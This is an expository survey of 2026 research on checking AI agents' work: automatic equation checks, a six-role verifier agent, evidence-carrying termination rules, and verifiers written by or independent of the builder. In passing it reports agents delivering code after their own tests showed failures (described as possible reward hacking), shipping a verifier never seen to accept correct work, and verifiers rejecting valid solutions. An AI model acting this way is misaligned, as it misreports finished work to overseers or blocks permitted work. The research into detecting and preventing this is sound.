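Training can't guarantee that a model will check a particular step. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used software to check each equation as soon as the model wrote it, so checking didn't depend on the model.

Suppose a model writes (a + b)² = a² + b². The software finds the finished equation and passes it to SymPy, a free algebra program, which tests it with some numbers. With a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5. The software then stops the model, deletes anything the model has written after the equation, and adds a sentence that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values. The model continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

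The software skips definitions, as well as equations to be solved, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which aren't meant to hold for every x. It interrupts at most three times per question.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 algebra and calculus problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
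| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |

The models wrote 6–7% more tokens, and each check took about 0.025 seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among answers in which an equation failed the check and didn't measurably change among the rest. This is good evidence that the interruptions caused the improvement.

Tsui added "Wait" after every answer, while this message appears only after a failed test. The test can still raise false alarms. For example, √(x²) = x is true in a problem where x is positive, but it fails the test if SymPy tries a negative number. Without interruptions, more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers contained an equation that failed the test, but only 37.6% of its answers were wrong, so some of the failures were in correct answers. Those could be false alarms or slips that the model later corrected.

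This method fixes the model's failure to decide to check its work and its failure to detect faulty algebra. It can't detect a misread question or an unsuitable approach if the algebra is sound. Depending on the model, 22–72% of wrong answers contained an equation that failed the test.

### A second agent that looks for errors

Most work doesn't consist of equations, so something has to work out what to check. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide this job among six roles, each played by a language model:

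- The extractor breaks the agent's work into separate claims.
- The compiler lists the checks that each claim must pass.
- The critic looks for a wrong result that would pass these checks or a right one that would fail them.
- The oracle proposes a way to carry out each check.
- The executor carries it out.
- The judger reviews whether the evidence settles the question.

If the claim is that a chess position is legal and the only test counts the kings, the critic should object that a position with an impossible check would pass. An ordinary program combines the test results into a verdict and never counts a crashed test as a pass.

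For the final result, the compiler receives the task but not the agent's work. This prevents the agent from replacing the task with an easier one, such as passing a particular set of tests.

An agent can submit claims to the verifier while it works, and it receives a counterexample for any that fail. In two of the three benchmarks, the harness also sent the agent back to work if it tried to finish without a verdict, up to three times for each final result. GPT-5.6 Luna served as the agent and played all six roles.

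| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed without the verifier | Passed with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent passed 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. Each version attempted each task once, so chance may explain some of these results, but probably not the whole difference. The work took about ten times as long with the verifier, and the agent without it was not allowed comparable extra effort, such as several independent attempts.

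On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical test to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

Sun and colleagues also applied the verifier to finished work. One task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. A candidate had passed the official tests, which used only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which rounding errors made the result break a condition stated in the task. The researchers call this reward hacking, but it may have been an ordinary bug. The agent's own stress test had already shown a similar failure, and the agent delivered the program anyway.

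The verifier mainly helps detect invalid outputs. The harness rule also makes it harder for an agent to skip the check or ignore the result, but the agent can still finish without a verdict after being sent back three times.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a stricter rule called evidence-carrying termination. An agent may declare its work complete only if records of its tool calls support every required part of the answer. The rule uses three documents:

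- The contract lists the required parts of the answer, the evidence each needs and the calculations allowed. Someone other than the agent writes it before the work begins.
- The ledger records every tool call, with its input, its result and whether it succeeded. The harness keeps it.
- The certificate is the agent's submission. It states each claim, cites the records behind it and names the calculation that leads from the records to the claim.

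A program without a language model then goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and to the current ledger. The program compares digests, which are short codes that change if the contents change.
2. Confirm that every required part is present and that there are no forbidden extras.
3. Confirm that every cited record exists and comes from a successful, validated call.
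4. Confirm that the records concern the right subject, such as the right customer and date.
5. Confirm that the contract allows the stated calculation.
6. Repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives the claimed value.

If any step fails, the program returns "continue" with the reason, and the agent goes back to work. The program also returns "continue" if it has an internal error. Otherwise it returns "complete".

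For the chess exercise, the contract could require a FEN string with White to move and the result of `is_valid()` for that exact string. It also needs a rule that the result must be `True`, because Liu's steps test whether claims have support, and a truthful claim that the position is illegal would pass.

Suppose the agent starts with the white rook on e2, giving check to the black king on e5:

| What the agent submits | Legality checks in the ledger | Decision |
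|---|---|---|
| Rook on e2, "legal" | None | Continue: no record to cite (step 3) |
| Rook on e2, "legal" | `False` for this position | Continue: the record contradicts the claim (step 6) |
| Rook on d2, "legal" | `False` for the old position | Continue: the record concerns another position (step 4) |
| Rook on d2, "legal" | `True` for this position | Complete |

The third row shows how the rule catches an agent that changes its work after the last test. For this one task, the rule reduces to a few lines:

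```python
def may_stop(fen, ledger):
    white_to_move = fen.split()[1] == "w"
    passed = any(r["tool"] == "is_valid" and r["fen"] == fen
                 and r["result"] is True for r in ledger)
    return white_to_move and passed
```

A harness could also run `is_valid()` itself, much as Bronder's program made the queries the model had skipped. The full rule is more useful when nobody can predict which tool calls an answer will need.

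Liu tested the rule on 22 invented tasks, such as looking up or adding values in a database. Agents began each task three times with all the evidence they needed and three times with some of it missing. The table compares the rule with an existing controller that judged whether the agent could stop, and with a language model that read the full record.

| What decides when to stop | Stopped too early (of 66) | Refused a finished answer (of 66) | Supported answers (of 132) |
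|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The rule used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller. Refusing to let an agent stop gives it another chance but doesn't make it better at the task, and in 35 of the 132 runs the agent never produced a supported answer within its limits.

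The rule prevents an agent from finishing without a required check, delivering work after a failed check, or claiming a result that the ledger contradicts. It doesn't improve the check itself, so the unreachable position with White's bishop on c4 would still pass. The contract may also leave out a requirement, and the records may be wrong.

### Verifiers that reject valid work

A harness that prevents an agent from stopping needs a verifier that accepts correct work, and models often fail to write one. Yin and colleagues tested verifiers written by 19 models on 4,993 solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones.

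In one task, a bank's agent had to handle a customer who wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any solution using an action outside a list of permitted actions. The list left out a harmless query, allowed by the task, that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used this query, so the verifier rejected them all.

Astra had tested the verifier on a solution of its own, but the test failed because that solution didn't include the query and because Astra had used up its allowance for running code. It delivered the verifier without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

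In the records the researchers analysed, 88–96% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Testing a verifier on one solution known to be correct would expose most of these errors, but an agent working on a new task may not have such a solution.

Verifiers in established benchmarks can be faulty too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original verifiers or answer keys had defects. In 35 of those, the verifier counted skipped tests as passed.

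Sun and colleagues' verifier sometimes applied instructions too literally. It rejected a correct program for using `sys`, a module that comes with Python, because the task listed only three other modules. Replacing the model behind the verifier with a stronger one fixed some errors, but not this one.

### Verifiers that share the author's blind spots

An agent can build the same misunderstanding into its program and its tests, as Kimi K3 did in Hamdi and colleagues' study. Sion and April (2026) therefore argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that someone other than the builder should produce the evidence that software is ready for release.

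To measure what independent verifiers add, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, including one for documents and payments, and write tests for them. Two verifiers, the same model in a fresh conversation and GPT-5.5, also wrote tests, first from the specification alone and then after reading the program. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services that contained 46 deliberate faults.

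| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the builder | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The experiment didn't produce any shared misreadings, because every program the builder wrote was correct. The builder's tests, however, were incomplete. For example, the service had to recognise a repeated payment request even if the user had logged out and back in. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a fault that broke this feature.

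The fresh conversation helped with only 11 of the 46 faults and made no difference on one of the three services. GPT-5.5 didn't improve on the builder's tests, whereas Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from a different model family helped most. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task.

Releasing a program only when it passed all of the verifier's tests from the fresh conversation would also have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of the failures came from a bug in the researchers' harness, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. The builder had pointed this out in one run when it refused to change its program. With the bug fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15.

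A separate verifier can also repeat the agent's mistake if it uses the agent's work as evidence. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query, but ranked the documents wrongly. The verifier checked the answer against the agent's ranking and passed it.

### Tasks without a sound verifier

GPT-4 solved many more planning problems and puzzles when a sound verifier checked its answers, but many tasks, such as writing a persuasive essay, have no such verifier. Even when a check exists, the verifier may be unable to run it. One of Sun and colleagues' tasks required an image-analysis model that couldn't run in the verifier's restricted environment, so the verifier left every candidate unverified.

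An agent can still check the parts of such work that have clear rules, such as whether the articles in a bibliography exist, and report the rest as unchecked. Sion and April propose a report that marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. A person then decides whether to release the work. They haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions. For a chess exercise, the report could mark the `is_valid()` check as verified, and mark whether a game could reach the position as not verified.
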